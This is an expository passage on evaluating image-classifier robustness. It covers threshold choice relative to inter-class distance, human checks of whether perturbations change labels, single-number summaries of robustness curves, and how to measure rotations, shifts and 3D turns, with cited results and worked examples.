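Testing at several thresholds helps, but no finite list of thresholds can rule out that the ranking of two classifiers reverses at a threshold not on the list. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two disjoint finite sets of thresholds, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has lower error at every threshold in the first set and the other has lower error at every threshold in the second.

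Their construction is one-dimensional. In a small version, four points belong to the low class, two at −6.5 and two at −8.5, and three belong to the high class, one at 5.5 and two at 7.5. Classifier A has its boundary at −5 and classifier B has its boundary at 5, so both classify all seven points correctly.

| Perturbation size | Errors of A | Errors of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
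| 3 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

A is better at sizes 1 and 3, and B at sizes 2 and 4. Only low points lie near A's boundary and only high points near B's, so moving a low point changes A's curve at these sizes without affecting B's, and adding more points can produce any number of reversals. Real curves are unlikely to alternate this regularly, but a tester can't rule out a crossing between two measured sizes without measuring there.

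### Inter-class distance

When two curves cross, the tester has to decide which side of the crossing matters, and so needs some idea of what counts as a large perturbation. Risse and colleagues suggest comparing the perturbation with the inter-class distance, the distance from an example to the nearest example of a different class. They measured this distance on samples of about 10,000 images per dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1, after removing duplicates and corrupted images.

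| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half of it | Smallest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 3.61 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.90 |

MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so turning one into a digit of another class nearly always means changing at least one pixel from almost black to almost white. An ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3 therefore looks reasonable for MNIST, but it is more than four times the smallest distance between classes of traffic signs. Even 8/255, or 0.031, is close to the limit for the signs. These comparisons also depend on the norm. The closest CIFAR-10 classes are nearer to each other than the closest MNIST classes in ℓ∞, but further apart in ℓ2.

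The table also lists half of each distance because conflicts begin there. Suppose two images of different classes lie a distance D apart. Averaging their pixel values gives an image at distance D/2 from each. If ε is at least D/2, robustness on each original requires the classifier to give the averaged image that original's class. The classifier can give it only one class, so at least one of the originals counts as an error. In the CIFAR-10 sample, these conflicts start at ε = 0.135, or about 34/255.

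Risse and colleagues state a higher threshold for CIFAR-10, about 0.25, which is roughly the full distance D. They write that from there any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness, because perturbations of that size can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Between D/2 and D, a classifier can still get both unchanged images right, although it can't be robust on both. From D upwards, robustness on one image means misclassifying the other even without a perturbation. The lower limit, D/2, is the relevant one for reading a robustness curve, because from there on no classifier can have zero error.

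The unavoidable error may be tiny at first, since a single close pair among 10,000 images forces an error of only 0.01%. The lowest error any classifier can reach on a sample at size ε is the smallest fraction of images that must be removed so that no two remaining images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other.

Accuracy and robustness need not conflict when perturbations are smaller than half the distance between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if all classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every example and under every perturbation up to r. This classifier assigns an image to the class with the closest member. A perturbed image is at most r from its original, so by the triangle inequality it is at least 2r − r = r from every other class. The classifier requires every possible member of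 each class, which no trained network has, so the proof shows that robustness at r is possible but not how to achieve it.

### How the sample affects the distance

Adding images to a sample can lower the smallest distance but never raise it. Yang and colleagues searched the full training sets and found minimum ℓ∞ distances of 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, both smaller than those Risse and colleagues had found in a smaller sample. Halving these distances gives 0.37 and 0.106. Some researchers have used an MNIST threshold of 0.4, which is below half the minimum distance in the smaller sample but above half the minimum distance in the full training set.

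A minimum also depends on very few images. From SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 training images before calculating a minimum of 0.094. One was very noisy, and the other two were duplicates with different labels, which would have made the minimum zero.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers*, built a test on the half distance. They add uniform random noise up to half the smallest ℓ∞ distance, which is 0.106 (27/255) for CIFAR-10, and report the relative change in accuracy:

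(accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise.

Perturbed images of different classes can't be identical at this size, so any loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle. At a noise limit of 0.10, just below the prescribed size, the adversarially trained network that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested does far better by this measure than the ordinary one.

This rule prevents the tester from picking a convenient threshold, but the size it gives has no connection with the noise a camera will produce in use. It isn't a guide to training either. When Siedel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different amounts of noise, a limit of 0.01, about a tenth of the half distance, gave the best accuracy on unchanged images.

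### Label changes within the threshold

Half the inter-class distance is only an upper limit on a sensible threshold. A dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible images, so the nearest possible image of another class is usually much closer than the nearest one in the dataset. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for these closer images around MNIST digits.

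The researchers' program altered 100 test digits within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 or 0.4. For each one, it slightly rotated and shifted digits of other classes, picked the one that then came closest to the original, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unmodified ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a class other than the original.

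| ℓ∞ limit | Altered by program: label changed | Altered by hand: label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, so poor image quality in the originals doesn't explain these figures. The half-distance rule doesn't prevent the problem either, because about a fifth of the digits could become another digit within a threshold of 0.3, which is below half the smallest distance even in the full training set.

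When a perturbation changes an image's true class, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published model with a mathematical proof of 87% accuracy on MNIST under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but its definition of accuracy assumes that no perturbation within the threshold changes the true class. The researchers also trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations, and the networks' answers on the altered digits matched the human labels less and less often.

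It is hard to choose one ε for all images because the smallest change that alters the true class differs from image to image. A model can meet a threshold below that size and still react to larger changes that people would ignore. If ε is above that size, a model that is robust up to ε must be wrong about the changed image. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise, so no ℓ2 threshold can allow the noise and exclude the pineapple.

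### Label changes at the usual CIFAR-10 threshold

MNIST thresholds are unusually large. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the problem disappears at the smaller threshold of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is less than a third of the half distance. They used the 2,629 of 10,000 test photographs that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions. The researchers counted a photograph as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

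By this rule, 727 photographs were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of another class. In the others, the original object was no longer clear. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Assuming people would correctly classify every perturbed photograph that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%, so a perfect score on this benchmark is probably not a sensible goal.

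The exact share of invalid images is uncertain because there were only three raters, all of whom worked on the project, and because CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that people also mislabel some of the originals. The share also depends on the model under attack. Research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that perturbations fool people more often when the search targets a robust network, so a search against an ordinary network would probably produce fewer invalid images at the same 8/255. Still, having people label the perturbed images checks a threshold more directly than measuring distances within the dataset, because it tests whether the label stays the same.

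### Reducing a curve to one number

Models are easier to rank by one number than by whole curves, and researchers have proposed several such measures. The simplest, which Brown and colleagues use in their advice to the Department of Defense, is the largest perturbation size at which accuracy stays at or above a required level. Stretching the perturbation axis changes this number but not the order of the models.

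*Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2021) measures robustness as the share of a range of perturbation sizes over which accuracy is acceptable. For a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images, with brightness changes from −0.5 to 0.5 and a required accuracy of 80%, the share is 57%. This share depends on the range chosen. Extending the range to run from −1 to 1 would halve the share if accuracy were below 80% throughout the added parts.

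The number of measured sizes also matters. For an MNIST network under blur, the share of levels that passed was 0.10% with 1,024 equally spaced levels but 6.25% with 16, although exactly one level passed in each case, presumably the one with no blur. Arcaini and colleagues therefore measure more densely where the accuracy curve might cross the required accuracy, which took 54 minutes instead of 27 hours for one MNIST test.

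If accuracy only falls as the size grows from zero, the share of the range with acceptable accuracy is the largest tolerated size divided by the length of the range. Re-expressing the axis then can't change which of two models ranks higher. It can change the ranking if accuracy is acceptable in several separate intervals, or on both sides of zero, as with brightness.

### Area under the curve

The area under the accuracy curve covers every perturbation size. If the curve falls to zero, the area equals the average size of the smallest damaging perturbation across images. The ranking index of Scionis and colleagues divides this area by that of a hypothetical model that matches the best model on each image. Because the divisor is the same for every model, the index ranks models in the same order as the average.

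Averaging over a robustness curve hides where on the curve a model is robust. Of the two CIFAR-10 models whose ℓ2 curves cross, the one that trails by 11 points at the usual threshold has the slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise considering the part of the curve that matters for the task when choosing between models.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) counts only the part of the area where accuracy is high enough for the model to be useful. With a required accuracy of 70% on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 scored higher than networks trained against larger ones. The others gained accuracy mainly at perturbation sizes where it was already below 70%, and lost accuracy at small sizes.

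An average can also reward gains on easy images more than gains on hard ones. In randomised smoothing, researchers often report the average certified radius, which is the mean of the guaranteed ℓ2 radii, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) rises steeply as p, the probability of the top class under noise, approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. All the specialised methods they examined raised the average but did worse on hard images than plain training on noisy images.

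They also compare two hypothetical classifiers on data with two equally common classes. One always predicts the same class, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the higher average radius with 50 noisy copies per input (0.565 against 0.544) and with 200 (0.913 against 0.909), but the other has the higher average with 100 (0.756 against 0.750). Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised their models and claimed the best results so far, seven relied on this average without improving accuracy at every radius.

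### How the axis changes an area

The area under an accuracy curve also depends on how the tester expresses the perturbation size. For fog, a tester can plot accuracy against visibility in metres or against its reciprocal, which rises as the fog thickens. Suppose model A has 90% accuracy at visibilities from 100 to 500 metres but only 50% from 50 to 100 metres, while model B has 80% throughout. Model A has the larger area when accuracy is plotted against visibility, but model B has the larger area when it is plotted against the reciprocal.

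| | 100–500 m | 50–100 m | Average over visibility | Average over 1/visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 85.6% | 67.8% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On the first axis, the clearer fog takes up 400 of the 450 metres, so A wins. On the second, which runs from 2 to 20 per kilometre, the clearer fog takes up only 8 of the 18 units, so B wins. At any given visibility, such as 200 metres (5 per kilometre), the ranking is the same on both axes.

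The formula that McCoppin and colleagues start from explains the reversal. They define robustness as an expected value,

R = ∫ f(δ) p(δ) dδ,

where f(δ) is the model's performance at size δ and p(δ) is the probability density of that size. A plain area corresponds to a constant p, as if every size on the axis were equally likely. Visibility and its reciprocal can't both be uniformly distributed, so each axis assumes a different mixture of fog.

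A tester who knows how often each condition occurs can use those frequencies instead. If visibility is below 100 metres in a tenth of the foggy hours, A's expected accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, compared with 80% for B. The result is the same on either axis.

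## Rotation angle and other geometric parameters

Rotating, shifting or enlarging an image changes where its content lies. Testers usually measure the size of such a change by its transformation parameter, the setting that produced it. This is an angle in degrees for a rotation, a number of pixels for a shift and a factor for an enlargement. Brown and colleagues recommend the angle for rotations. It is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the image's resolution or the scale of its colour values.

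Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give the formula for a rotation followed by a shift. With positions measured from the centre of the image, a rotation by θ and a shift by (δu, δv) move the content at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

For example, a rotation of 30° followed by a shift of three pixels to the right moves the point (10, 0) to (11.7, 5). Three numbers describe this perturbation (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), while an additive perturbation of a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072.

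### Why pixel distance fails

Pixel norms can be very misleading measures of geometric changes. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it by one pixel, with a new stripe entering at the edge, swaps black and white at every pixel. The ℓ2 size of this change is √3072, or 55.4, the largest possible for an image of that size, yet the picture looks the same. Replacing the stripes with uniform grey, which destroys the pattern, has an ℓ2 size of only 27.7. Shifting the stripes by two pixels restores the original values, so that shift has an ℓ2 size of zero.

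Coarser patterns reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes an eighth of the values and has an ℓ2 size of 19.6, which is still 39 times the usual CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.5. Engstrom and colleagues note that a small enough pixel distance is sufficient for two images to look alike, but not necessary.

### What an angle hides

Rotating an image about its centre by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r · sin(θ/2), so points farther from the centre move more. A rotation of 30° moves the middle of an edge by about 7 pixels in a 28-pixel-wide MNIST digit and by about 58 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide photograph. Both movements are 26% of the image's width, because a given angle produces the same relative movement at any resolution. A shift of three pixels, by contrast, is 11% of the digit's width but 1.3% of the photograph's.

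The effect of a given angle also depends on what the image shows. A plain disc at the centre looks the same at every angle, but a 6 turned by 180° becomes a 9, so a model that still answers "6" is wrong. The same can happen to whole words. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses images of text that spell a different string when turned upside down, and asks vision-language models to predict that string from the upright image. Across five wordings of the question, Qwen3-VL-8B never got more than about 2% right. Before using a range of angles, a tester therefore has to check that the correct answer stays the same throughout the range, as with a pixel threshold.

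### Wrap-around, interpolation and filled corners

Angles repeat after 360°, so subtracting one orientation from another can give the wrong size. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, define the angle between orientations a₁ and a₂ as

θ = min(|a₁ − a₂|, 360° − |a₁ − a₂|).

A change from 10° to 350° then has a size of 20° instead of 340°, and no rotation is larger than 180°. The formula drops the direction of the turn, which can matter. *RotBench* (2025) asked models whether a photograph had been turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Turns of 90° and 270° are the same size in opposite directions, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 51% of the 90° turns and 9% of the 270° turns. Part of that gap may come from a preference for the answer "90°", but averaging the two results would hide the gap whatever its cause.

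Most points in a rotated image land between pixels, so the software has to calculate their values. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. A pixel that lies a columns and b rows away gets the weight (1 − a)(1 − b). This averaging blurs fine detail. If a tester shifts an image of alternating black and white one-pixel stripes by half a pixel, each new value is the average of a black and a white pixel, and the whole image turns grey. A whole-pixel shift does far less damage because it needs no averaging and keeps the stripes sharp.

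Blur also accumulates over repeated transformations. Rotating a photograph by 10° and then back by 10° gives a softer picture than the original, although the angles add up to zero. *Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) avoids this by adding up all the movements first and transforming the original image once.

Rotating a square image also pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves four empty triangles. For angles up to 90°, the empty share of the frame is 1 − 2/(1 + sin θ + cos θ). It is 7% at 10°, 15% at 30° and 17% at 45°, and returns to zero at 90°. A robustness curve for rotation therefore mixes the effect of the angle with that of the missing corners, and may improve past 45° simply because the corners come back. One solution is to test only quarter turns, which need neither filling nor interpolation, but this leaves very few points on the curve. *Semantic Richness or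 Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) uses quarter turns for photographs, but angles from 10° to 90° for handwritten characters, whose white background hides the filling.

### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

Engstrom and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of worst-case rotations and shifts. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's width: 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. They then compared several ways of choosing the transformation for each image:

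- a single random draw
- the worst of ten random draws
- a gradient search, which starts at a random setting and takes 200 steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss
- a grid search, which tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction.

The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
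| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search did no better than a single random draw at finding damaging rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although it is the standard tool for pixel perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss, which has many small peaks and flat stretches when plotted against angle and shift, so a gradient search can get stuck on a low peak. The damaging angles for an image often form separate groups, so a network may misclassify the image at one angle, classify it correctly at a larger one and misclassify it again at a still larger one. With only three parameters, a tester can try them all on a grid, which is impossible with thousands of pixel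 values.

Even the grid can miss damaging settings, because its angles are 2° apart, so these accuracies are upper limits.

Rotations alone reduced accuracy to 71.0%, 24.7% and 45.0% on the three datasets, and shifts alone reduced it to 89.8%, 66.2% and 60.4%. Rotations lowered accuracy more, but the comparison depends on the ranges chosen for each. Rotating an MNIST digit by 30° moves points in the frame by about 5.5 pixels on average, while the largest shift along one axis is 3 pixels.

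Lost corners don't explain the results. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on images with a black border wide enough to keep all the content in the frame, using networks trained on such images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. However, the method of filling the corners does affect accuracy. Networks trained with black corners lost considerable accuracy when tested on corners filled with a mirror image of the picture, and vice versa. A published angle therefore doesn't fully describe the perturbation unless the filling method is also reported.

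Training against pixel perturbations didn't protect the networks from rotations and shifts. Under a grid search over angles and shifts, an MNIST network adversarially trained in ℓ∞ fell to 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, with 6.0% against 2.8%. How a model ranks on robustness to pixel perturbations is therefore a poor guide to how it ranks on rotations and shifts.

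These figures are dated, since they come from networks built in 2017 or earlier that saw few rotated images in standard training. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised accuracy under grid search to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations, combined with a majority vote over several transformed copies of each test image, raised accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

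### Recent tests of image rotation

More recent models still respond very differently to rotations and shifts. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well DINOv2, a widely used vision network, divides photographs into labelled regions. The score for overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 on unchanged photographs. It was 0.760 when the researchers shifted the image and moved the part that left the frame to the opposite side, but fell to 0.456 after a quarter turn. Neither change involved interpolation or empty corners, so the rotation itself caused the drop.

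Qiu and colleagues asked vision-language models whether one image was a rotated version of another. The table gives the share of rotated pairs that each model recognised.

| Model | Photographs, quarter turns | Sketches, quarter turns | Handwritten characters, 10° to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 85% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 73% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29% | 6% | 14% |

(The handwritten characters come from 50 scripts, many of them rare.)

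All three models have since had successors. The figures show how much the effect of the same quarter turn depends on the kind of image, but they aren't points on a robustness curve. They average over angles, and they measure whether a model recognises a rotation, which it could fail to do even if it named every rotated object correctly.

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) comes closer to practical use because it examined how models caption real photographs of products. Rotation lowered the odds of a correct caption by 86.8% for a GPT model, 59.3% for Llama and 91.5% for Molmo. If a model captions 90% of upright photographs correctly, an 86.8% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 54%. This is a large effect, but comparing rotated with upright photographs doesn't show at what angle accuracy starts to fall.

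### Adding degrees to pixels and scale factors

A perturbation that combines several transformations needs a single size to be plotted on one axis. The simplest measure is the Euclidean norm of the parameters, but it depends on their units. For example, with angles in degrees, a rotation of 20° has size 20, while a rotation of 5° plus a shift of three pixels has size 5.8. With angles in radians, the sizes are 0.35 and 3.0, which reverses their order.

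Scale factors pose another difficulty because a factor of 1, not 0, leaves the image unchanged. Doubling and halving undo each other, yet the factors 2 and 0.5 differ from 1 by different amounts. Taking the absolute value of the natural logarithm solves this by giving both a size of 0.69, but it doesn't determine how many degrees of rotation are equivalent to a doubling.

Engstrom and colleagues set a separate limit for each parameter, which avoids adding unlike quantities. This works for a single threshold, but a curve requires a series of thresholds, so the tester must choose how much to raise each limit relative to the others. Raising the limits from 10° and one pixel to 20° and two pixels, for example, pairs each additional 10° with one additional pixel, and a different ratio could favour a different model.

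Putting all the transformations in one matrix still requires this choice. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) describes rotation, shift, cropping and scaling together by a matrix with six entries, and limits how far each entry may move from its value for an unchanged image. The limit is 0.3 on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. A rotation by θ changes the entries by sin θ and 1 − cos θ, so a limit of 0.3 allows rotations of up to 17°. A limit of 1.0 allows quarter turns and lets the image shrink to a point. The paper also controls the strength by the number of search steps, so the limit alone doesn't describe how severe the test was.

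A more natural common unit is the distance that pixels move. Zhang and Wang let every pixel move separately and measure the perturbation by the farthest that any pixel moves. They suggest a limit of about 1% of the image's width, or 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The same measure can cover rotations, shifts and enlargements, because each moves every point by a known distance. Under the 0.3-pixel limit, a CIFAR-10 image can rotate by only about 0.8°, while the 30° that Engstrom and colleagues allowed moves its corners by almost 12 pixels.

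They also disagree about gradient search, which Zhang and Wang found effective. A likely reason is that Zhang and Wang's search can move each of the 1,024 pixels separately, which gives it many more ways around a low peak in the loss than a search over one angle and two shifts. Sun and colleagues report that adding such separate movements to rotations and shifts made the loss much smoother.

Whether a test moves pixels separately or together can also reverse a conclusion about training, so "geometric robustness" is too vague a label for the results of either kind of test. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, networks trained more thoroughly against pixel perturbations withstood separate pixel movements better but tended to do worse against rotations and shifts.

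### Geodesic distance

Pixel movement does not depend on what the image shows, so a rotation has the same size for a face as for a disc, which looks unchanged. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposed a measure that takes the image into account. The paper starts from a weakness of the ℓ2 distance, which stops growing once an object no longer overlaps its old position, however much further the object moves or turns.

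Their measure follows the image through all the stages of the transformation. It has five steps:

1. Take the set of all images that the allowed transformations can produce from one original. Mathematicians call such a set a manifold.
2. Draw a path through this set from the original to the transformed image. Every point on the path is itself a transformed version of the original.
3. Measure the length of the path by adding up the ℓ2 changes over very short steps. If I(t) is the image at time t, with t running from 0 to 1, the length is ∫ ‖dI/dt‖₂ dt.
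4. Find the shortest such path. Its length is the geodesic distance.
5. Divide by the ℓ2 norm of the original image.

A model's score for one image is the smallest normalised distance at which its answer changes. The overall score is the average over images, and a higher score means a more robust model.

In one simple example, a greyscale image shows a white square four pixels wide on a black background, and the only allowed transformation is a horizontal shift. Each pixel of shift turns four pixels black on one side of the square and four white on the other, so it adds √8, or about 2.83, to the path length. The norm of the image is 4.

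| Shift | ℓ2 distance | Geodesic distance | Divided by the image's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 pixels | 5.7 | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 12 pixels | 5.7 | 33.9 | 8.5 |

The ℓ2 distance doesn't distinguish a shift of four pixels from one of twelve, but the geodesic distance is three times as large for the twelve-pixel shift.

For rotation alone, the geodesic distance is the angle multiplied by a factor that depends on the image, because an image changes at the same rate throughout a turn, apart from the effects of interpolation and lost corners. The factor is zero for a centred disc and high for an image with fine detail far from the centre. For any one image, angle and geodesic distance therefore put rotations of up to a half turn in the same order, but they differ in how they compare one image with another.

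Geodesic distance doesn't solve the problem of the one-pixel stripes. When the stripes shift by one pixel, they pass through uniform grey, and the path is as long as the ℓ2 distance, 55.4. Divided by the norm, this shift has a size of 1.4, twice that of the same shift for the white square, although the stripes' shift is much harder to see. Like ℓ2 distance, geodesic distance measures changes in pixel values, but it measures them along the path the image takes as it shifts.

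The division in the last step makes the score independent of contrast, since doubling every pixel value doubles both the path and the norm. Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019) call this step crucial in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, which applies the measure to images of skin lesions and breast tissue. But the division also makes the score depend on the brightness of the background. If the square is black on a white background of 28 by 28 pixels, each pixel of shift still adds 2.83 to the path, but the norm is 27.7 instead of 4, so the normalised size of every shift falls to about a seventh of what it was. Scores for dark and light images are therefore hard to compare, even when the shapes and movements are the same.

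### Computing the geodesic score

To find the smallest damaging transformation, Manitest searches a grid of transformation parameters, with steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9° for rotations and 0.1 for scale. It starts from the unchanged image, visits the grid points in order of geodesic distance and stops at the first one where the classifier's prediction changes. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the search can miss a damaging rotation that lies between two grid points.

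Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, developed a faster method, ManiFool. It calculates which small change to the current image's pixel values would most weaken the classifier's answer, then applies a small amount of the allowed transformation that comes closest to that change. It repeats these steps until the answer changes.

ManiFool also simplifies the distance. It assumes that the direct path between the two images is the shortest, divides it into short steps and adds up the ℓ2 distances between successive images x₀, x₁, …, x_N:

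d ≈ ‖x₁ − x₀‖₂ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖₂ + … + ‖x_N − x_(N−1)‖₂.

Kanbak and colleagues compared the two searches on 1,000 MNIST digits and a small network, calculating the distance in the same way for both.

| Allowed transformations | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time per image | Manitest time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotations | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
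| Shifts and scaling | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Shifts, rotations and scaling | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's scores are between 1% and 9% higher, so the transformations it found were slightly larger than needed to make the classifier fail. Both methods give lower scores when they allow more kinds of transformation, because the classifier then has more ways to fail. A score therefore can't be interpreted without the list of allowed transformations.

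Networks with similar accuracy can have very different geodesic scores. Fawzi and Frossard trained two-layer and three-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The networks had similar error rates on unchanged photographs, at 25.0% and 22.7%, but the three-layer network had a much higher invariance score. The ranking of two classifiers can also depend on the kind of transformation. On MNIST, Fawzi and Frossard compared a convolutional network with a classifier built on scattering transforms, which use fixed mathematical filters. The convolutional network scored lower for shifts (1.7 against 2.1) but slightly higher for rotations with scaling (1.9 against 1.8).

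On ImageNet, Kanbak and colleagues found that deeper networks scored higher within each family of designs. Between families, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks under random transformations of a given geodesic size, but the ranking was somewhat different for worst-case scores.

Training can raise the score quickly. One extra pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, altered by ManiFool, raised a network's score from 1.13 to 1.78. Random transformations of the same typical geodesic size raised it to 1.55, and with unaltered images it was 1.10. ManiFool was also used to measure the scores, which might favour the network trained on its images. But that network also became more robust to random transformations, so it hadn't only learned to withstand ManiFool's search.

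### Parameters or geodesic distance

Kanbak and colleagues reject a plain distance between parameters because it ignores the different nature of angles, shifts and scale factors. They are right that adding these quantities together gives a result that depends on arbitrary units. Engstrom and colleagues rightly object that the geodesic score is harder to interpret than limits on angle and shift. An engineer who knows that a camera may tilt by up to 10° can use a result for 10°, but not a score of 1.13.

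For a single kind of transformation, the parameter itself is a better axis than geodesic distance because it is easy to read and doesn't require adding unlike quantities. For combined transformations, a separate limit on each parameter is enough if the tester knows the range of each one in use. Geodesic distance is most useful for ranking models on the same images under combined transformations when those ranges are unknown.

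Engstrom and colleagues also doubt that ManiFool comes close to the true minimum, because gradient methods often miss damaging rotations. The comparison with Manitest only partly answers this objection. It used MNIST, where Engstrom and colleagues saw fewer misleading peaks than in photographs, and Manitest was too slow for the ImageNet networks. The ImageNet scores may therefore overstate robustness by unknown amounts that differ between networks.

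### Rotation in three dimensions

Turning a photograph is a rotation in the plane, while turning the object or moving the camera around it is a rotation in space, which reveals surfaces that the original image doesn't contain. Software can't produce this second kind of rotation from one photograph alone, so testers use three-dimensional models or several photographs of the same object.

Any change of orientation in space is equivalent to one turn about one axis. If the matrices R₁ and R₂ describe the orientation before and after, the relative rotation is R = R₂R₁ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The angle of the turn is

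θ = arccos((tr R − 1)/2),

where the trace, tr R, is the sum of the three diagonal entries. For example, a quarter turn about a vertical axis followed by a quarter turn about a horizontal one gives a matrix with a trace of 0 and an angle of 120°, not the 180° that adding the two turns would suggest. The angle always lies between 0° and 180°, and for turns about a single fixed axis it agrees with the wrap-around formula.

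This angle is a valid distance between orientations, but it leaves out the axis of rotation. A 15° turn about the line of sight tilts the picture, while one about the vertical axis shows more of one side of the object. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) showed GPT-5.2 pairs of images in which an object had turned 15° about one of three axes, and asked for the direction and angle of the turn. The model answered only one case correctly, a rightward turn. A test of robustness to 3D rotation should therefore report results for each axis separately.

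Symmetry causes the same problem as it does in the plane, since a round vase looks the same from every side. Wang and colleagues started with 100 products photographed on a turntable at intervals of 5° and removed 27 whose symmetry made their orientation ambiguous. They then tested 12 vision-language models on pairs of views. On average, the models correctly detected whether the object had turned in 87.8% of cases. The models classified the turn correctly as small (under 60°), medium or large (over 120°) in only 40.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 53.1%. These results don't rule out robust recognition, because a model that can't estimate an angle may still recognise the object at that angle. They do suggest that testers should take the size of a rotation from the turntable rather than from such a model's estimate.

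*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) plots segmentation scores against the angle between views. The scores of all the vision networks it tested, including DINOv3 and CLIP, fell steadily as the angle increased. The biggest drops came between 15° and 30°, so a test that started at 45° would have missed them.

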